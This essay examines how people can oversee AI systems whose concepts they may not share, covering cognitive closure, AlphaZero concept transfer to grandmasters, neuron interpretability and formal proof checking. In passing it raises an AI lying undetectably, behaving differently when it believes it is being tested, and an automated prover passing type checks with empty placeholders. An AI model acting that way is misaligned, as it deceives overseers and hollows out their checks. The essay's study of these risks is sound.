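# Overseeing AI systems whose concepts people cannot grasp

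## What would it mean for an AI's concept to exceed human grasp?

People oversee an artificial intelligence (AI) system by approving it for some use, correcting it when it goes wrong, restricting what it may do, and stopping it. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI systems, is meant to inform those decisions by letting people understand what a system computes. This assumes that people can understand it. A system that outperforms every human expert may do so partly by using concepts that no human has. Some of those concepts might stay out of human reach for good, which raises the question of what oversight could still achieve in that case.

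### Networks, activations and concepts

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions built in layers. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into a list of numbers, and each layer transforms that list until the last layer produces an output. The list at one layer, for one input, is called an activation. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts the network's settings, often many billions of them, until the outputs improve. They do not write the rules by which the numbers change, so nobody has designed the finished network's mechanism, meaning the internal computation that leads from input to output.

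*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and minimal, meaning that it contains no irrelevant information. Its example is the concept of a beak, which a person who grasps it can use to identify birds. So grasping a concept means being able to apply it to new cases, and repeating a description of beaks is not enough. Schut and colleagues represent a concept inside a network as a direction. An activation of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and the concept is a vector *v* in the same space. The larger the sum *v*₁*a*₁ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ for an activation *a*, the more strongly the concept is present. They call this a strong assumption, though one with a surprising amount of empirical support, and acknowledge that they may miss concepts that a network stores in some other form.

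*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes interpretability as a communication problem in which people need to learn the machine's concepts and convey their own, usually to make the machine do what they want. For this, an explanation must do more than sound right. *Week 10*, Bau Lab's teaching notes on interpretability, separates plausible explanations, which make intuitive sense, from faithful ones, which match what the model computes, and puts faithfulness first when the two conflict.

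Overseers need different amounts of understanding to approve, correct, restrict or stop a system. To approve it, they must predict how it will behave in untested situations. To correct it, they need some idea of where the fault lies, and to restrict it, they must know which uses are dangerous. Stopping it requires the least understanding, because a reliable alarm and a working switch are enough even if nobody knows why the alarm went off.

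*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, gives two reasons why unfamiliar concepts would weaken oversight. First, people could not check the system's account of itself. A modern physicist who arrived in the year 500 with a bag of electronics would struggle to explain how they worked, and a system in the same position could also lie with little risk of being caught. Second, efforts to correct the system could fail. If engineers built in a safety rule about human beings, and the system later reorganised its concepts so that "human being" no longer referred to anything, the rule would remain but would not apply to anyone.

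Been Kim, who worked on both the Schut and the Hewitt papers, drew human knowledge (H) and machine knowledge (M) as two overlapping regions. The overlap, M ∩ H, is shared knowledge, H − M is knowledge only humans have, and M − H contains the machine-only concepts, which a model uses but no person yet has. Schut and colleagues complain that most interpretability research has tried to fit all of M into the overlap. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that even the concepts in the overlap are really shared. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well and named it the "sentiment neuron". Such a unit may still differ from the human notion of sentiment in systematic ways that the name hides.

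Superhuman performance does not prove that M − H contains anything. Schut and colleagues point out that it can come from computing power alone. Early chess engines, for example, got their strength by examining vastly more variations than a person can. The diagram also doesn't show whether H can grow, which matters a great deal.

### Unlearned, unsurveyable and closed

People use the phrase "beyond human understanding" for at least three situations, which call for different responses from an overseer.

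An unlearned concept is one that people lack but could acquire. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo went against centuries of Go teaching with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and it won the game. Bau Lab summarises a study by Shin and colleagues of 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo, the professionals' decisions improved, as judged by a superhuman program, and moves that nobody had played before became more common and better than traditional ones. This is good evidence that people learned something from machines, but weaker evidence that they grasped any particular concept, because the data cannot show what the players learned or even that AlphaGo caused the change. Hewitt and colleagues say that people still do not understand the general idea behind move 37. Schut and colleagues ran a more direct test in chess, where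 they tried to teach grandmasters concepts from the program AlphaZero.

Every method of oversight remains available for an unlearned concept, and teaching or new vocabulary can help most because it can close the gap completely. But whether a concept is learnable depends on who is trying to learn it. Schut and colleagues chose world-class chess players because AlphaZero's concepts might lie just beyond what such players already know. A safety inspector may start much further from the concepts of the AI being inspected.

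A computation is unsurveyable when every step is clear but there are too many steps for anyone to go through. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) mentions the example of chess, where the possible continuations of a position form a finite tree that is far too big to search exhaustively. Anyone who knows the rules can check any single branch. A neural network's computation is also unsurveyable. Hewitt and colleagues observe that researchers have access to every operation in the network, but nobody considers this sufficient for understanding it. They draw a parallel with the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring diagram biologists have mapped without coming to understand the animal.

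An overseer can check a stated fact about the result of such a computation without retracing its steps (computers already check proofs too long for people to read). A summary that leaves out most of the detail may be enough, or another AI system can read the computation for the overseer. Better notation helps only if the computation has a shorter description that people could find, and it may not have one.

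A closed concept is one that no human could grasp, however long they studied and whatever teaching or notation they had. The usual illustration is that a monkey presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. Nobody can give an undisputed example for humans, because stating the concept would show that a person can grasp it. People could still check facts that they can state in their own terms, such as that a machine-designed drug does not damage the liver. They could also accept a rough description, knowing that it leaves out the core of the concept. An AI might understand the concept well but still could not fully explain it to people.

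### Are any concepts closed to people?

The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. In his view, minds are biological products and differ in what they can conceive, just as bodies differ in what they can do. A property that some minds cannot grasp is no less real. McGinn calls closure absolute if no possible mind could solve the problem, and relative if some other kind of mind could. For example, armadillos cannot do elementary arithmetic, but humans can. A concept that a machine could hold but people never could would be a case of relative closure.

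McGinn argues that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness and that humans cannot conceive of it. Introspection acquaints people with their conscious states but not with how those states depend on the brain. Observing the brain reveals spatial properties, and McGinn holds that no spatial property could make that dependence intelligible. Inference from observation does not help either, because explaining physical data requires only more physical concepts. He adds that the obstacle is not complexity, because descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still be stumped if they formed their concepts in the same way.

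Deutsch denies that anything is closed to people in this sense. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think whatever an artificial general intelligence could think, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and technology can equalise both. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. In a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted at the start of the forum thread *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that we might be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory. Deutsch replies that if brains are only too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference,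 as pencil and paper did for centuries. He considers the claim that the difference is one of kind "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch also responded to the suggestion that some concepts might need special hardware. He said that this hardware could only be another piece of brain exchanging signals with the rest, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job.

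McGinn's argument has been the easier one to attack. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that he confuses two senses of understanding: having a true theory of something, and having that theory make intuitive sense. His evidence is mostly people's bafflement, which bears only on the second. Physicists have an extremely accurate theory of quantum phenomena, even though many of them find those phenomena impossible to picture. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, add the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can count its faces and derive its symmetries, though probably none of them can visualise it. If grasping a concept means being able to apply it to new cases, mathematicians grasp the tesseract, and an overseer needs no more than that ability.

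The objection does not apply to McGinn's claim about inference, which is about the concepts people can form, not how they feel about them. But that claim is tied to consciousness. McGinn allows that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection. If a network's concepts are directions in a space of numbers, they are at least mathematical objects that anyone can write down. This is very limited access, because people can have the vector without knowing what the concept is about. Still, McGinn's argument does not show that they could never find out.

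Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from computing to understanding. One commenter in the forum thread remarks that, with an infinite notebook and infinite time, he could probably work out a value of the fast-growing Ackermann function, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. A person could likewise carry out a network's arithmetic by hand and get the right answer to every new case, while the concept, if it was anywhere, was in the notebook. Another participant replies that Deutsch means universality of explanation, which is more than universality of computation. That seems a fair reading, but Deutsch then needs a separate argument that people have universality of explanation, and people would have trouble noticing explanations they cannot form. The charge of supernaturalism does not supply that argument, since McGinn's hidden property is a natural one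 that is hidden because of how human brains are.

Boudry and colleagues put the burden of proof on McGinn's side. In their view, anyone who declares something a permanent mystery should show that no combination of instruments, mathematics, computers and cooperating minds could bring people closer to understanding it. It is hard to see how anyone could meet that demand, so it works better as a reason not to assume closure than as a proof that there is none.

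Even if Deutsch is right that no concept is closed to people, some computations would still be impossible for anyone to survey. He grants this in the Patel interview, noting that many instances of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Boudry and colleagues expect any limits of inquiry to show up as diminishing returns rather than a sudden stop. If so, an overseer who had studied a system for years without success could not tell whether a closed concept or an unsurveyable computation was responsible. Overseers have to plan for unsurveyable computations whether or not closed concepts exist.

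### Understanding and justified reliance

Deutsch proposes using technology to make up for the brain's slowness. But a person who accepts what a computer has worked out without being able to follow it is relying on the computer. That can be reasonable. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Chess players likewise trust engines whose moves make no sense to them. Scientists also rely on one another. Boudry and colleagues note that probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson.

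Vlerick and Boudry describe how a careful thinker may fail to make sense of a theory and still judge it correct, because it came out of reliable inquiry and thorough testing. Relying on an AI system could be justified in the same way. People would need evidence that the system will do what they require of it under the conditions in which they will use it, but this evidence need not explain how the system works.

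The strength of test evidence depends on what is being tested. Metformin went through animal studies and clinical trials, and a molecule behaves the same whether or not it is in a trial. A chess engine's moves lead to a win or a loss that anyone can see on the board. An AI system may offer neither advantage. The Chicago essay asks whether a system's answers could depend on whether it believes it is in training. If they did, a clean record in tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

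Understanding does not guarantee that reliance is justified. A student can thoroughly understand Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, and still be wrong about the solar system. Similarly, an overseer who has mastered a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a network is wrong about the network, and is probably worse off than a colleague who admits to not understanding it.

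A fallback is a way of overseeing a system that does not require people to understand it fully, and four have attracted serious work. Verification checks whether the system or its output has a given property, which is a true-or-false statement about behaviour or internal state. The check uses an exact wording of the property, called a specification. Approximate explanation describes what the model computes in human terms and accepts that some information is lost, preferably a measured amount. AI explainers are AI systems that describe or judge another AI system for a person, who then needs grounds for trusting the explainer. Extending human thought means devising words, notation and tools that let people grasp what they could not grasp before.

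## Do AI systems already hold concepts that people lack?

Overseers need the four fallbacks more urgently if AI systems already hold concepts that people lack. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts. Players have written about the game for centuries, so it is fairly clear what people know, and programs have outplayed the best human players for decades. One of those programs, DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned only from the rules and from playing against itself, so it cannot have copied anything from people.

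Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for new concepts and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They released a preprint in 2023 and then a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025). The journal version gives the grandmasters' results as numbers of puzzles, which makes them easier to judge.

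### Finding candidate concepts

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For each position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many lines that it tried and rated lower. Schut and colleagues reasoned that any concept behind the choice of the preferred line should be more strongly present along that line than along a worse one.

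They turned this into an optimisation problem. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the activation at a given layer after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation after *t* moves of a worse line. They looked for a vector *v* such that

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to the end of the line,

where the dot stands for the sum of products that measures how strongly a concept is present. Many vectors may satisfy all these inequalities. The method picks the one with the smallest total |*v*₁| + … + |*v*ₙ|, which tends to be a vector with mostly zero entries. This is how the researchers put into practice the idea that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. (Taken literally, a vector made up entirely of zeros satisfies every inequality, so the working version must exclude it somehow.) For plans that succeed by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They also added worse lines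 that branch off later in the sequence, which leaves fewer vectors that fit by accident. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima for a computer to get stuck in.

The search for *v* uses no human labels. The researchers steered it towards advanced ideas by choosing positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed on the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so the differences between them were things AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

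A vector found this way may fit only one position, so the researchers next tested whether each candidate could be taught. For each one, they collected prototypes, which are other positions where the preferred line satisfies the same inequalities. The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

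The students that trained on prototypes learned more. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. But these students also did better than the comparison group on random positions, so the prototypes may have been good teaching material in general, as well as conveying a particular concept.

Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the candidates were eliminated at this stage. Both versions of the paper link this figure to the choice of a student that does not know the concept, so plausibly the available students already knew most of the candidates. Neither version says that 97.6% is the share of AlphaZero's concepts that cannot be taught.

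The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions through AlphaZero's network, using both its own games and games between grandmasters, and compared how many independent directions the activations covered. At layer 19 the figure was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones. At layer 23 it was 6,771 against 6,544. AlphaZero's games thus covered about 5% and 3% more directions. For each candidate vector, they then measured how well they could rebuild it from *k* of the main directions in each set of games:

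novelty = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games).

They kept a candidate only if the score was positive for every *k* they tried. This removed 27.1% of those remaining, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The score compares games, which are an imperfect record of what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but almost never get the chance to play it, or may avoid it because it is too risky when time is short. Such an idea would look new by this measure. The filter gives reasonable evidence that AlphaZero plays in ways that people do not, but only indirect evidence that people lack the concept.

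### Teaching the grandmasters

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to solve the puzzles unaided. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

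| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four grandmasters improved, by five, three, two and one puzzles. Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. The preprint put the fourth grandmaster's final score at 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The journal version gives 7 of 15 but still prints the preprint's gain of six percentage points.

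The results for individual concepts were more mixed, with scores rising on eight of the thirteen, staying level on three and falling on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, since the mix of rises and falls implies 0.3 or more. The average would still be well above zero with the larger error, but the thirteen concepts were spread over four people, so they are not thirteen independent tests. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

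A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The student networks were compared with students trained on random positions, but no grandmaster spent the second phase studying unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. The players may therefore have learned something vaguer than the specific concepts, such as that the answer is usually a quiet move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that elite players are harder to prime than weaker ones because they look for non-obvious ideas all the time. That reply has some merit, but the scoring makes the problem worse, because a player who had only become better at guessing AlphaZero's preferences would also have scored higher. Puzzles also vary in difficulty, and with only four per concept, a single easy one moves the score by 25 percentage points.

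In the first puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which leaves Black's king slightly exposed. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and has the better position. If Black's pawn had not moved, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to sacrifice a pawn right in front of its own king, an idea that the grandmaster called "not natural".

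That player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards. If grasping a concept means applying it to new cases, this suggests the player may have partly grasped it, although nobody involved could state it. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They describe the concept roughly as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, and warn that this may not capture its depth. They also fitted a graph that linked it to two concepts with human names, gaining space and recapturing material, which any club player would recognise.

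The concept may be a new combination of old ideas. Forcing a pawn to move and sacrificing a queen are both familiar, but AlphaZero does them at surprising times. This still counts as knowledge that people lacked, since the world's best players missed it. But it is only mildly unfamiliar, because an expert who sees the whole line can follow why it works.

The study provides little evidence about concepts that people are unable to learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a network had already been able to learn, and few people could be better placed to learn them than world champions. The grandmasters showed no improvement on five concepts, but four puzzles and limited time with the champions are enough to explain this without assuming that those concepts were harder to learn. The method also assumes a single concept behind each plan, when there may be several.

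### How much do machines and people share?

Earlier work found a large overlap between AlphaZero's concepts and human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) used probing, which fits a simple formula to predict a known concept from a network's activations. Probing accurately predicted many human chess concepts, even though nothing in AlphaZero's training had encouraged it to play like a person. A second method, which looked for patterns in the activations without using labels, also found several factors that people could interpret. AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly at about the stage of training when many of the human concepts became predictable.

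Successful probes show that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. Still, AlphaZero learned much of what people know about chess on its own, which counts against the expectation that a superhuman system would be entirely strange.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader claim about shared concepts in his essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. The essay is about neurons, the individual units whose values make up an activation. Many researchers believed that most neurons were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things. A well-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons, so unrelated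 concepts share neurons. Researchers built tools to separate these concepts. For instance, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an additional network to extract interpretable features from a small language model.

Cammarata helped to establish this view and now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. When he looked again for a single thing the cat-and-car neuron might be detecting, he saw that both kinds of image contain a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction. He attributes many other apparent jumbles to the way neurons develop during training. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself",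 which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata's preliminary figures come from Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. He counts neuron poles, apparently the two directions in which a neuron's value can move, and estimates that about 90% of them have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He says much larger models look similar but leaves the details to a companion paper that had not appeared when the essay came out.

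Some staff at OpenAI compared the essay to the great moments of scientific history. But Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told readers that the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

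The definition matters because the numbers have changed so quickly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in an early language model, GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500. A sample of that size is accurate to within about four percentage points, so most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as one meaning. The earlier work on GPT-2 used a numerical test. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers found explanations that matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 neurons with a correlation of at least 0.8, but failed to capture the vast majority. An explanation that names a neuron's main meaning could score well below 0.8. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are therefore not directly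 comparable.

People are also good at finding a theme in almost any list. The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things. The list seems random until one learns that everything on it comes from Italy. The example shows that a neuron's inputs could share a hidden theme, but also that a clever reader could easily find a theme that isn't there. A description deserves more trust if it predicts how the neuron will respond to new inputs, including inputs that should leave it inactive. The V-shape account has some support of this kind, as Hindustan Times reports that the V-shape neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

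If Cammarata is roughly right, people can describe most of what single neurons in a language model respond to, even when they have no word for it. He mentions a neuron that responds to the righteousness someone feels when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. Probably no language has a word for that feeling, yet most people understand the description at once. The lack of a word for a concept is therefore poor evidence that people cannot learn it.

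Readable neurons would not settle whether AI systems hold concepts that people lack. Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons, Hindustan Times reports. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The AlphaZero concepts were combinations too, since each was a direction that could draw on many of the network's neurons. Someone could know what every one of those neurons does and still not know what the direction means, so Cammarata's findings and those of Schut and colleagues could both be right. In a model with a million neurons, the unexplained 2% would also amount to 20,000 neurons, and any truly foreign concepts would be more likely to turn up there than among the neurons that are easy to explain.

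### The pull of human labels

Researchers usually find the concepts they already have names for. A probe needs labelled examples, so the probes of McGrath and colleagues could only detect concepts that people already had. Finding hundreds of these would not reveal how many others a network contains. Similarly, Hyperdimensional quotes Cammarata as saying that he used to think of neurons as "human-shaped nouns", such as a car or a curve, and now thinks more about what each neuron lets through to the rest of the network. When he gets stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns.

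Schut and colleagues note that any description in ordinary language will make a concept resemble existing ones, because words carry existing ideas. The same applies to natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. The researchers tried to avoid this by searching for concepts without using words and teaching them through puzzles. But without labels it is hard to tell what the search has found, and they ended up with a concept they could partly teach but not quite name.

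Counting the units nobody can name tends to overstate how foreign a network is, but a count of its human concepts can also mislead, by overstating how much it tends to share with people. A label such as "king safety", like the name "sentiment neuron", may fit a direction in most positions and fail in exactly the ones where AlphaZero plays something surprising. Experiments with language models have also found machine-only synonyms, which are words that affect a model in the same way though people see no connection between them.

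### Do stronger models become stranger?

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported a conjecture by Chris Olah, a founder of modern interpretability research, about how the difficulty of interpreting models changes as they improve. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because they have only half-formed versions of useful concepts. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like people's, so interpretation gets easier again. Beyond human ability, models start to learn concepts that people do not have, and interpretation becomes harder once more.

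This would make overseers' work easier at first and harder later. Cammarata's essay partly fits the rising part of the curve, since he says that bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. But he reports the same pattern in models with trillions of parameters, with no sign so far of the decline that Olah expected at the far end. Language models of that size are better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, so it is hard to say where they belong on the curve.

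A study of chess suggests that an AI's concepts can become strange to people earlier than Olah's curve implies. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level, roughly where the curve should be near its peak. In the early layers they could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, and 50% is no better than guessing for a concept present in half the positions.

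Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards alien representations. Another explanation is that the deeper layers are already selecting a move and have dropped information they no longer need. A failed probe shows that a particular human concept is hard to read at that layer, but it doesn't show whether something alien has replaced it. Either way, the same network can look quite human in one layer and much less so in another, which makes it hard to represent as one point on a curve.

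Similarly, the main reply to Olah's conjecture is that concepts do not lie on a single scale from subhuman to superhuman. A system can grasp one thing poorly and another very well. It can also divide up the world in a way that is neither better nor worse than the human way, because it started from different inputs and learned for a different purpose. For example, a neuron that detects "iy" is useful in a language model that learns from fragments of text, but not to a person who learned to speak before learning to read, so the concept is foreign to people without being more advanced than theirs.

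AlphaZero, too, is hard to place on a single scale. It is far stronger than any human player, yet many familiar chess concepts can be read from its activations, and grandmasters seem to be able to learn at least some of its unfamiliar ones. Olah's curve may still be right as an average, with the share of foreign concepts growing as systems become more capable than people. But an average would not help much with a particular decision, because an overseer cannot tell from a model's capability whether people share the concept behind a given answer. The available methods for checking are best at finding concepts that people do share.

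## Can results and properties be checked without knowing how the system works?

An overseer may be able to verify an answer even without knowing whether people share the concept behind it. The overseer can check each result as the system produces it, or prove in advance that the system has some property for every input it could receive. Neither method requires anyone to understand how the system works, but both require someone to write down exactly what counts as a correct result or an acceptable system.

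### Checking a proof

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to 8,051. If they try dividing by each prime number in turn, they succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. But when a machine gives them 83 and 97, they can check the answer with one multiplication, without knowing how the machine found it.

A mathematical proof can also be much easier to check than to find. If a proof has 20 steps and there are 10 plausible moves at each step, a blind search could face 10²⁰ sequences, while a reader of the finished proof checks only 20 steps. The gap is smaller in real cases. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI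 solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to the company, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. Formalising takes time because mathematicians leave out many small steps that someone must fill in before a computer can check the proof.

Lean is a programming language and proof checker for this purpose. An author writes the theorem as a formal statement, which Lean treats as a type, an exact description of what would count as a proof. The proof is an object that must fit this description. A small program called the kernel applies fixed rules to every step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check does not depend on where the proof came from, so people can accept a proof from a system they neither understand nor trust.

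People checking a formal proof still have to look for gaps and hidden assumptions. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that lets users skip a step temporarily, and users can also add their own axioms. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, count a formal proof as successful only if it uses neither. But gaps can take other forms. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes two attempts to formalise the disproof. In one, an automated system found that Lean's libraries lacked the number theory it needed and filled the gap with placeholders that passed the type check but proved nothing. The other team finished only by taking the two deepest results as unproven hypotheses. Anyone can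 see those hypotheses in the theorem's statement, but understanding them takes some training.

The formal statement may also differ from what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing any number by zero. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but they can give a familiar-looking formula an unfamiliar meaning. The kernel cannot detect the difference because it has only the formal statement. People have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and decide whether it matches what the author meant.

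### Tymoczko's objection

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody can follow long before AI systems could write them. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed that any map containing one of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map whose colouring would yield a colouring of the original, so no smallest counterexample exists. The computer ran for more than 1,000 hours, and no person could go through its calculations.

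In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that Appel and Haken's result had not been proved in the traditional sense, because mathematicians had expected a proof to be something a person could survey from beginning to end. Anyone who accepted the result was relying on evidence that a machine had worked properly, the sort of evidence that supports an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who begins to announce results by saying that the proof is too long to include but that he has checked it. The other Martians trust him, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted reason for believing a theorem.

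Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how people check proofs and has nothing to do with what a proof is. Surveyable proofs can also be wrong. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake for eleven years. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the modern proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. This let people rely on a small general-purpose checker that others had used on many unrelated problems, instead of on programs written for this one theorem.

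A person who accepts Gonthier's Coq proof is still trusting a machine, so his work doesn't refute Tymoczko. But trusting the machine is much better than trusting Simon, because anyone can rerun the check, even on a different computer, while Simon's fellow Martians have only his word. Even after it has been checked, the proof gives people little idea of why four colours are enough.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

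In 2026 mathematicians were in something like the Martians' situation. On 1 August OpenAI published a 249-page document containing ten results by an internal model. Each result came with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* stated that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

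The next release was far larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes as 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more.

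Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the majority that lack Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The number of failures is irrelevant to a result with a sound formal proof, but it matters a lot for a manuscript without one, because a model that attempts 4,000 problems has 4,000 chances to write a convincing but wrong proof.

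The 42% may also overstate how much help a particular specialist gets. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant, and that one of those seven had a Lean proof. Seven is a tiny sample, but these were the papers he would have wanted to use.

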